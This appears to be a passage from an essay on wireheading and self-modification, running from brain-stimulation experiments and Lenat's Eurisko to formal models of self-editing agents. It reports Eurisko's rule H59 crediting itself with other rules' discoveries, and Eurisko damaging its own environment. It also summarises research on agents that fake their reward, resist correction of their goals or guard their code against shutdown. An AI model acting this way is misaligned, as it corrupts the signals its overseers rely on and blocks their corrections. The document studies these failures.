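Loss of self-activation is a condition that can follow damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and say, if asked, that their minds were empty. When another person prompts them, they can often hold a conversation, solve a problem or do a chore, but they tend to stop when the prompting stops.

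An edited program with something like loss of self-activation could answer every question in a test suite, because the test supplies the prompt. The worked example's assumption that a catatonic copy never passes may therefore not hold. The fault would appear only when the program had to start a task by itself, so a good test would leave the copy alone for a while with something worth doing.

Clinical catatonia differs from both the patients' condition and the mice's. A person with catatonia may not respond even when prompted directly, hold a limb wherever a doctor places it, resist being moved, or repeat the same words and gestures. Some people with catatonia become agitated instead of still. It can accompany mood disorders, schizophrenia and many physical illnesses, and it often improves with sedatives such as lorazepam. The term fits software only loosely, since an edited agent that answers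 questions but starts nothing is more like the patients who lack self-activation.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The experiments behind the idea of wireheading were originally meant to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, according to an account by the psychologist James Olds reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*. Olds and Peter Milner, his colleague at McGill University, found instead that rats would work for a pulse of current to certain parts of the brain. They reported this in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954).

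NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes an experiment in which each rat had an electrode in its brain and a lever in its box. For three hours, pressing the lever sent current to the electrode, and for another 30 minutes it did nothing. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted how many contained at least one press. They took the stimulation to be rewarding if a rat pressed more when the current was on, and unpleasant if it pressed less. Stimulating some sites made no difference. Olds and Milner described the reward's control over rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" used in animal experiments.

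*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a later review, gives the rates at which rats pressed a pedal in a box. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or fewer after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. It was about 200 an hour at some sites in the front of the brain, often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in part of the midbrain. Each pulse lasted half a second at most, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get another.

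Olds used a maze with the pedal at the far end to test whether the rats were seeking the current or whether it just made them twitch a foot compulsively. Hungry rats running for the current learned the maze almost as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats running for the current endured far more pain than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating.

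Olds reports that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing a pedal to stimulate their own brains for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate, whereas in the popular version of the story the rats press until they die. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Direct access to a reward signal can therefore take over an animal's behaviour, but whether it does depends on the signal.

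Surgeons have since put electrodes into human brains, and at least one patient came to behave like the rats. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and his colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

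The woman evidently knew what was happening and sometimes wanted it to stop. This put her in a better position than the wireheaded program, which by assumption has no motive left to undo its edit, but she still could not stop by herself. She asked her family, who did not feel the current, to take control of the device, but they gave it back.

### Parts that evolved together

The mice lost a signal they obviously needed, and the rats received one that no rat had evolved to handle. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that changes that look like improvements would also go wrong, because evolution adapted each part of the brain to the other parts as they are. For example, the rest of the human brain evolved alongside a frontal cortex of the present size, so enlarging the cortex could cause problems. The change might still seem an obvious upgrade, since our frontal cortex is unusually large compared with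 those of related species.

His main example is Williams syndrome, caused by the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. They struggle with most kinds of thinking, especially about shapes, but talk fluently and have large vocabularies. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who attributes some of this to the back of the cortex being smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are not. On Deacon's account, signals from the front, including certain social emotions, therefore have too much influence.

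Readers disputed the example. One suggested that people with Williams syndrome talk well because talking is the one mental skill they can practise, but agreed that practice would not explain their lack of fear. Another said that their language is less impressive on close analysis and contains characteristic grammatical errors. Even if Deacon is right, a normal frontal cortex in a reduced brain is only indirect evidence of what an enlarged one would do in a normal brain.

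Psychosis is stronger evidence that brains are fragile. Tumours, drugs and lack of sleep can all cause it, and the leading explanations Yudkowsky mentions involve fairly subtle imbalances in the brain's signalling chemicals. He says evolution has tested brains over thousands of generations, but this makes them robust only to the conditions they were tested in.

One reader replied that robustness is a basic characteristic of living systems, which usually tolerate changes in the concentration of their active compounds. The dopamine-deficient mice give this some support. A day after their last dose, they still moved about normally at night, although Fujita and colleagues cite a measurement of less than 2 per cent of normal dopamine in the striatum at that point. But the reader added that a system which resists failure also resists deliberate improvement. If so, robustness reduces the harm from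 bad edits but also the benefit from good ones.

Modularity would help more, because it would let someone improve one part without changing the others. A reader pointed out that surgeons can transplant kidneys, although evolution never prepared the body for transplants, because organs are fairly separate. But a kidney exchanges only a few kinds of fluid with the rest of the body, through a few large tubes, while the frontal cortex has connections all over the brain, and a replacement would have to work with all of them.

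The reader who seems most optimistic proposed enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, waiting a few years for the brain to adapt, and then enlarging it again. The idea is reasonable, since people do recover some abilities after severe brain injuries. Yudkowsky objects that each change may use up some of the brain's tolerance for change. The fifth change would then be riskier than a first change of the same size, because the first four would already have moved the brain away from the conditions it evolved for. Nobody has tested whether waiting restores that tolerance. If it doesn't, early successes would not compound, because each one would make the next attempt more dangerous.

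The economist Robin Hanson suggested avoiding the imbalance by speeding up every part of the brain in the same proportion. Evolution had to work with slow components, so their slowness doesn't suggest that faster ones would be harmful. He also thought it was a good bet to add neurons in proportion throughout the brain, then experiment with the relative sizes of its regions. Another reader noted that these proposals mostly suit a brain already copied into a computer.

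Even if the whole brain sped up uniformly, the outside world would still run at its usual speed. The brain has no single clock, and it learns partly by linking events that occur close together in time. To a mind running ten times faster, thunder that arrives three seconds after the lightning would seem to arrive half a minute later, and the mind might fail to connect the two. The reader who raised this problem thought people might adapt, but did not expect it to be straightforward. Hanson's proposal does avoid putting one part of the brain in conflict with another, so it answers Yudkowsky's main argument better than the appeal to kidneys does.

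### Changes that nobody notices

Yudkowsky had once planned to experiment on a duplicate of his own copied brain. By 2009 he was warning that a duplicate might not reveal the worst problems, because some kinds of madness could take a long time to appear. Each edit could also shift the person's goals a little by changing the balance of their emotions, and the person might never notice.

One reader described a mild version. An antidepressant greatly improved their mood and energy but also made them prone to pointless arguments, and they suspected that a less introspective person would have missed the connection. Anyone who checked only mood and energy would have called the drug a complete success. The reader could at least stop taking it.

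Another reader thought Yudkowsky's worry was unfounded, because people's values change throughout their lives and they are usually pleased with the result, which they judge by their current values. A reply pointed out that a person who deleted their own intelligence would not regret it either. And ordinary changes of mind come from experience and argument, which people can at least partly follow. Someone who finds they no longer care about their friends after a brain operation has no comparable reason to trust the change.

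Yudkowsky thought that some minds could be less fragile than this. He said an AI with a clean, modular design could make a billion upgrades in a row with guarantees that each was correct. A reader doubted this, because one might prove that a new memory module works as specified without proving that it makes the whole system better in an unpredictable environment. The engineer-like program would not qualify as clean and modular, because its weights are opaque.

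### Why evolution might leave an improvement unused

We also have reason to distrust simple improvements before anyone tries them. Yudkowsky (1996) proposed in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically increased intelligence does not last. If a simple mutation made people much cleverer with no drawback, it would probably have occurred and spread long ago. An easy enhancement that people still lack therefore probably has a drawback, even if nobody has found it.

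Memory drugs that increase the activity of acetylcholine, another signalling chemical, illustrate the reasoning. If more acetylcholine improved memory and did nothing else, we would expect the brain to make more already. Perhaps the extra memories displace others, which would be a good reason to refuse the drug. Or perhaps making the chemical used energy that our ancestors could not spare, which would hardly matter to people who have plenty of food.

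The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: if it is really an improvement, why have we not evolved it? They list several answers that would justify going ahead:

- *Circumstances have changed.* Food is plentiful for many people, and caesarean sections have relaxed the limit that the birth canal set on the size of a baby's head. Modern life also demands different abilities.
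- *Evolution's standard is not ours.* Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. A gene that produced geniuses who wanted only one child would tend to die out, however much the geniuses enjoyed their lives or helped other people.
- *Evolution could not get there.* An improvement may need several changes at once, each harmful alone, or a material that living cells cannot make. It may also be so recent an advantage that it has not had time to spread.

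If none of these applies, Bostrom and Sandberg would suspect a hidden drawback. Their question can help separate promising changes from suspicious ones in advance, but answering it requires knowing what the change does, so a person altering neurons at random cannot answer it.

Yudkowsky had anticipated several of these exceptions. His plan was to stimulate regions of a child's brain associated with particular emotions, hoping to strengthen one mental ability at the expense of others. He admitted that there was basically no way to predict the side effects, so he proposed wiring up chimpanzees for a year first to find out what went wrong. He later described that period as a wild and reckless youth.

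The same question applies to the engineer-like program. Training has already adjusted its weights to raise a score, so a simple change that greatly raised the same score would be a little suspicious. But training stops when the money or the data runs out, and the score may leave out things the program cares about, so improvements surely remain. Yudkowsky overstated the case when he wrote that his law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident," since blind mutation produced human intelligence.

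## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

Eurisko edited itself, unlike the mice, rats and patients. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976, developed it at Stanford University, and described what went wrong when it changed its own rules.

Lenat's earlier program, AM, invented mathematical concepts by altering and combining the ones it already had. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to steer towards promising concepts. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it reached. His remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, using the methods that had worked on sets and numbers. He needed about six years to get good results, although the remedy had looked easy.

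### How it worked

Eurisko kept its knowledge in units, one for each concept, and each unit had named slots for information. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had a slot for the categories the gun belonged to and another for the person or rule that had created the unit. It also had two scores between 0 and 1,000. One, called Worth, measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from them. The other measured how useful the unit had been in Eurisko's own work, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

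Eurisko picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and took a task from that topic's agenda, which ranked tasks by the reasons for doing them. A task might be to find prime numbers that read the same backwards. The program then ran the heuristics that seemed relevant until they finished or time ran out. If the task failed, it usually went back on the agenda with new tasks that might help it succeed later.

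Each heuristic was also a unit with its own slots and worth, so one rule could alter another just as it could alter the description of a gun. Separate slots held a rule's actions, a quick test of whether the rule might apply, and a stricter test. Eurisko defined a special class for rules about rules, though Lenat saw no need for one. It kept the class because such rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat estimated that judging a new rule took about ten times as much effort as judging a new concept, because it can mean using the rule to create and test a dozen concepts.

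### One rule changes another

Lenat's clearest example of a self-edit concerns a rule called H12. Because H12 had often succeeded, another rule recommended trying to generalise it, and Eurisko added the task to an agenda. When Eurisko reached the task, one of the rules it ran found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND. That rule made a new version, H12′, which used OR instead and so passed the test when any one condition held, rather than only when all of them did.

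H12′ therefore passed the quick test for relevance much more often, but it passed the stricter test no more often than before, so the extra passes were false alarms. Eurisko detected this, deleted H12′ and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another forbade generalising the quick test, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were probably too strict, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

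Eurisko handled this edit fairly safely, because it kept the original H12 while trying the new version and could undo the change by deleting one unit. The failure also made Eurisko slightly better at editing itself, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. But the lesson ruled out one kind of bad edit without suggesting a good one. Eurisko also had to run H12′ to identify the problem, whereas a programmer who knew what the quick test was for could have guessed it.

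### Where the edits went wrong

H59 was one of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, and its worth soon rose to 999. Lenat was excited, but at first could not understand what made the rule so good. Close monitoring revealed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is wireheading, though Eurisko had nothing like a desire for pleasure. One rule assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries, and the scoring system promoted it. Lenat investigated because the rule's score was so high. A rule that assigned itself credit less often might have settled at a score of 700 and looked like a moderately good heuristic.

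Lenat found this sort of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He had thus decided that Eurisko needed some fixed parts long before Yampolskiy raised the question.

Another failure ended by luck, without Lenat having to step in as he did with H59. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. If the deletions had happened in a different order, the program might have lost most of the rules it had written and been left with the ones people had typed in.

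Both stories come from Lenat's 1983 paper, and he is the only source for them. He gives no log of either run, and during his lifetime he was known for keeping the program's code to himself. The stories are probably true in outline, since a researcher has little reason to invent bugs in his own program, but his account doesn't show how often such bugs occurred.

Eurisko fared worse when it edited its own machinery. Lenat had stored the procedure for choosing topics, tasks and rules as units so that the program could improve it. He reports that its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs", and blames its poor grasp of programming and learning. About half of Eurisko's own functions were also represented as units. They were written in LISP, which has two tests of equality: EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster, checks whether they are the same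 object in memory. Eurisko went through its code replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because EQ treats structures with the same contents as different if they are stored in different places.

The program also discovered atoms, the basic symbols of LISP, and began to overwrite data attached to them, which the surrounding system needed. Lenat says that this let the program destroy its own environment and that he then had trouble stopping it. This episode is the closest thing to catatonia in his account. He concluded that large programs are so delicate that almost any random change causes an error. Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it edited functions that he had already divided into short pieces, each in a slot that indicated its purpose.

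### The fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game from the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, and the rules run to more than a hundred pages. Most of the battles are tactically trivial, so the better fleet usually wins. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before.

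Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the designs, simulated battles between the old and new fleets, and looked for differences that explained who had won. Its changes were random at first, but it gradually turned the results into rules, such as preferring smaller ships with more armour. The final fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships similar to those Eurisko had started with. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and Eurisko with 46.

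Eurisko found some of its best ideas by accident. In one simulation, one side's only surviving ship was a lifeboat, which the enemy could not hit however long the battle went on. Eurisko then made it a rule to include such a ship in its fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, he could leave that ship in front, repair all the others and start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

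Much of this involved exploiting loopholes in the rules. Damage to a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before. Lenat points out that the aim was to win a tournament and that little of this would apply to a real navy. Finding loopholes was the achievement there, but in H59's case the loophole was in Eurisko's own scoring system. A program that is good at finding gaps in a rulebook may also find them in its evaluator, if it can reach that too.

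The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. It had learned the first time that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, and this general rule helped it design one of the new ships. The earlier gain thus made a later one easier, at least within one game.

The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine for players, reported the 1981 result and printed the fleet, so Lenat is not the only source for it. Other details are less certain. Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox write in an entry on the forum LessWrong that the organisers changed the rules a week before the second tournament, and later threatened to cancel the event if Lenat entered again. Lenat mentions neither in his paper, which he wrote while still looking forward to the 1983 tournament.

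### How much Lenat did

Designing the first fleet took Eurisko some 1,300 hours of computing time. Lenat looked through the results about every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, deleting heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He estimates that he deserves 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and says that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the unusual designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

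Lenat was one of Eurisko's evaluators, and the program could not change how he judged its rules. If a bad rule would have distorted the search for weeks, he might remove it the next morning. This makes it hard to say how well Eurisko would have improved itself alone.

Human experts also helped in microchip design. Gibbons, an electronics professor, told Lenat early on that Eurisko was working at too low a level of detail, and Lenat changed the level. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that Eurisko came up with some novel designs for three-dimensional chips over three experiments. One device computed two logical functions at once. According to Lenat, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

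Results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. These included 11 useful heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to invert any operation whose inverse the program would need. Eurisko arrived at it after finding that multiplying is quick and factorising is slow. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which was the kind of discovery Lenat had built it to make.

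### Why it slowed

Writing in 1983, Lenat thought Eurisko was working. He set out to explain why AM had stopped finding much and why the first attempts to discover heuristics had failed for so long. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute both problems to representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows.

AM defined each concept by a short piece of LISP. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP is close enough to mathematics that small changes to short definitions often produced something meaningful, even though AM had little understanding of what the definitions meant. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same kinds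 of change then produced mostly rubbish, so AM's early successes made later ones harder to find.

Heuristics were worse suited to editing from the start. Each had only two main slots, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some slots held more than a page of code. When Lenat let heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible "time after time". So he split the two slots into dozens of specialised ones. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old editing methods began to produce a high proportion of useful rules. New subjects still needed new kinds of slot, and Eurisko learned to define some itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes a passage in which he and Brown call finding a suitable representation as serious a bottleneck as building tools for people to enter knowledge.

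Ken Haase, who built a successor called Cyrano at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified a related problem. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that a program can keep discovering things only if it can use each new concept as raw material for the next. His example of failure is the AM heuristic that led to numbers. It replaced every item in a list with the same mark, so that all lists of five items became identical. Lenat looked at the result and named it "Numbers". AM could go on to define addition, but the heuristic worked only with a few simple ways of altering lists and could not be applied to the concept it had just created. AM used the heuristic only once, so by Haase's standard even this very good discovery was a dead end.

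Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either one much. Lenat admits that his is circular, since he drew his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures they are meant to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded or failed. Haase was more generous, and thought it unusual in AI that Lenat had gone back to examine his program's problems.

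In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance, Yudkowsky argued instead that Eurisko's self-improvements did not lead to enough further self-improvements to keep the process going. The program varied its rules by something like mutation or by applying other simple rules. In his view, being able to rewrite itself did not help it much, because it understood little of what it was rewriting and lacked the insight that lets people skip most of the bad options.

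H12 supports Yudkowsky, since Eurisko made the change without predicting its effect. But in a simulation of evolving animals, the program learned which traits to change together, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat. The animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly once Eurisko's rules guided the mutations.

The new slots support Lenat's explanation, because they made the same editing methods far more successful without making the program more insightful. Yet Lenat was largely responsible for this change, which seems to have done more than any other to make Eurisko good at editing itself. Eurisko could add to the scheme, but nothing suggests that it could have invented it from page-long blocks of code. So the two explanations fit together fairly well, since a good representation let a program with little understanding make useful edits, but someone with more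 understanding had to supply that representation.

Eurisko was also limited in practice because, as Alex_Altair and colleagues note, someone had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new subject. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts that he hoped eventually to connect to Eurisko.

### The recovered code

For decades, few people could check any of this. *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a LessWrong post, calls it baffling that so successful a program had almost no follow-up. In November 2023, a programmer called White_Flame remembered that Lenat's thesis had told readers which files to take if they wanted to "steal AM". A search for the file names led to a public archive of Stanford's old computer system. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive held Lenat's files from his Stanford days,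 including both programs. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived form of the original LISP system.

Anyone can now read Eurisko's rules and see how it assigned worth, rather than relying on Lenat's descriptions. But the stories about H59 and the self-deleting rule concern particular runs, which the source code doesn't record. Lenat did much of the later work on machines at Xerox, where the program and its accumulated changes were stored partly as saved copies of the computer's memory. These copies are probably lost. Someone could still test part of his account by running Eurisko for 1,300 hours and seeing what it produces when nobody removes the bad rules each morning.

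## Idealised agents that can rewrite their own goals

Eurisko rarely knew what an edit would do before trying it. Theorists have studied the opposite case, an agent with unlimited computing power that can work out the consequences of every edit in advance. Such an agent has no need to become smarter, so these models are of little use for studying self-improvement. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises one sophisticated model for assuming unbounded computation, which leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. The models are more useful for understanding wireheading and goal change. If an agent knows it could give itself a perfect score forever, its choice depends on how it evaluates its future, and more intelligence would not change that choice.

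### Utility, policy and value

A *utility function* assigns a number to how well things are going. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. A *value function* gives the total utility an agent can expect from here on if it follows a particular policy. In chess, the utility function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The policy determines the moves, and the value function estimates how good a position is for a player who keeps following that policy.

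Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn these ideas into a formal model. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, meaning an observation that may include a reward. The utility function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

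where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less the agent cares about the distant future. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent also has beliefs, which assign some probability to every possible percept.

In the standard version of this model, actions affect only the world. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part, which selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent makes no edit if it selects its current one again. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and knows exactly what each edit does. Learning does not count as an edit, because an agent that improves with practice is still following one policy, which already specifies how to respond to experience.

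Their example is a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives a reward in return. The program discovers that, because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After it types the command, every position has the highest possible utility, and the program only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

### Three ways to score the future

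A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but expects to keep acting as it does now, whatever edit it makes. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its edited self would act.

Suppose the chess program has one chance to type the command and can do so without losing a turn. Its original utility function values playing well at 0.6 a turn and playing carelessly at 0.1, both invented numbers. After the edit it will play carelessly, because its new utility function rates all moves equally. With γ at 0.9, all three agents value never typing the command at 0.6 × 10 = 6, but they assign different values to typing it.

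| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to play | Value of keeping its goals | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later utility function | Well or carelessly; it makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Well | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Carelessly after this turn | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

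The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the present turn and 0.9 for all the careless turns that follow.

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that sets its utility to 1, because that policy reaches the highest possible total. The agent may correctly foresee how badly it will play afterwards, but it will count that play as perfect. They also prove that for an ignorant agent, no edit changes the value it calculates, so a policy that is optimal by its standard may include any edit, even one that accidentally wrecks its own circuits. Either agent can end up doing arbitrarily badly by its original goals.

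For a realistic agent, the theorem shows that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen. In the proof, a new policy that would act less well after some percept has a lower expected value than the current one, because the agent gives every percept some probability. An optimal agent will therefore not choose it. The policy it does choose is still optimal, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make edits that leave its behaviour as good as before, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

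Bill Hibbard had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent edits itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this rule also protects ignorant agents, since they expect no gain from any edit. But the protection is weak, because the ignorant chess program would type the command if it also gave the program a bonus of 0.01.

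Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the agent's definition already contains the right standard and perfect foresight. The result still identifies what an agent needs to resist the command. The earlier break-even calculations were also based on the realistic view, since they measured every outcome against the goals the program had before the edit.

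Preserving an agent's original goals is desirable only to the extent that those goals are good. If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will prefer to keep it unchanged. The agent may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

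A realistic agent might have a good reason to change its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes one: other agents can at least partly observe the change and will treat the agent better because of it. Suppose a foundation offers to triple the malaria program's budget if the program also comes to care about tuberculosis. If the program then spent a third of the new budget on tuberculosis, it would still have twice as much for malaria as before, so the change might be worthwhile even judged by malaria alone. The theorem excludes such offers by assuming that what the agent observes never depends on its edits. That assumption is doubtful for a program whose owners can inspect its code.

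### The delusion box

The theorem also leaves another way to cheat. The chess program's original utility was the reward that arrived through the text interface. A realistic version of the program would refuse to change its utility function, but it could tamper with the chessboard program to make it report a win every turn. The chess program would then stop playing chess while keeping its original goal of receiving reward. Everitt and colleagues reserve "wireheading" for this kind of tampering with incoming evidence, but the broader sense used so far also covers editing the utility function.

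Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use an imaginary device, the delusion box, to study such tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs a program on everything that passes through. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program whenever it acts. They consider four kinds of agent, all with unlimited computing power, and give mostly informal arguments about what each would do.

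The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that it receives as part of its observations, so it sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. At first it doesn't know whether its world contains a box. Let P be the probability it gives to there being one, and r the average reward it could get without using the box if there is. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box gave the maximum reward. The first figure is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), so an agent that can average 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that can average 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. As with the break-even probability, doing well already raises the threshold, but the agent will probably reach it just by exploring.

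The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and prefers to get it early. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success, which is usually quicker than actually reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to generate predictable observations, such as an endless row of zeros.

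Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, or at least does not use it consistently. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. Observations it wrote itself rule out nothing about the world outside the box, so it prefers real ones. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to general intelligence in the real world, because only it behaves as designed. However, most designers want something besides knowledge, and an agent that values only knowledge has no reason to avoid experiments that harm people.

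The box affects the three cheating agents differently. The reinforcement-learning agent has to fake only its reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau remark that it is better off in this respect than a human drug user, because it can still reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to fake their observations, which blinds them to the world.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code. The agent can now die, so its ability to see danger matters. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets perfect reward as long as its code stays intact, so it has only survival left to work for. Ring and Orseau argue that it behaves exactly like an agent designed only to preserve its own code in a simplified case, where the environment can replace the agent with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always does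 the same thing and gets no reward. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then deceive itself. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which leads to wrong predictions, and not seeing it.

A wireheaded agent need not be passive. The rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation did nothing to protect their electrodes from the experimenters, but an agent that could plan might. Everitt and colleagues see the same danger in hedonistic agents, though they say some might not care whether anyone shut them down.

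*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, includes a version of the delusion box. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. A utility function that depended on the actual state of the plants would remove this incentive. Hibbard's paper proposes something similar, defining utility on the agent's model of the world rather than on its raw observations. The agent would still need a model accurate enough to predict that the bucket changes its observations without watering the plants.

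*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats rewriting the reward function, as with the chess program's command, and corrupting its inputs, as with the bucket, as separate problems. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but protecting the function's inputs takes further design. The paper's method can establish that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that an agent with a possible reason will do so.

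### Agents that make small mistakes

All these agents choose perfectly by their own standards. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) start from the realistic agent and make it slightly imperfect. They find that self-modification can make one kind of imperfection exponentially worse over time, while three others stay within fixed bounds.

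Imperfect optimisation is the dangerous kind. An *ε-optimiser* makes choices whose expected total utility falls short of the best available by at most ε (epsilon), a small number. Suppose the agent has two actions, one worth 1 per step and the other worth nothing. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best possible total is 10. Let ε be 0.1, or 1 per cent of that. Now suppose a series of self-edits makes the agent take the good action for 44 steps and the worthless one forever after. Measured from the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, because later rewards are heavily discounted. This is less than ε, so an ε-optimiser can accept the plan even though it will earn nothing from step 45 onwards.

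In general, a loss at step t counts at the start for only γ^(t−1) times its size. The margin of error therefore allows a loss at step t of up to

ε / γ^(t−1)

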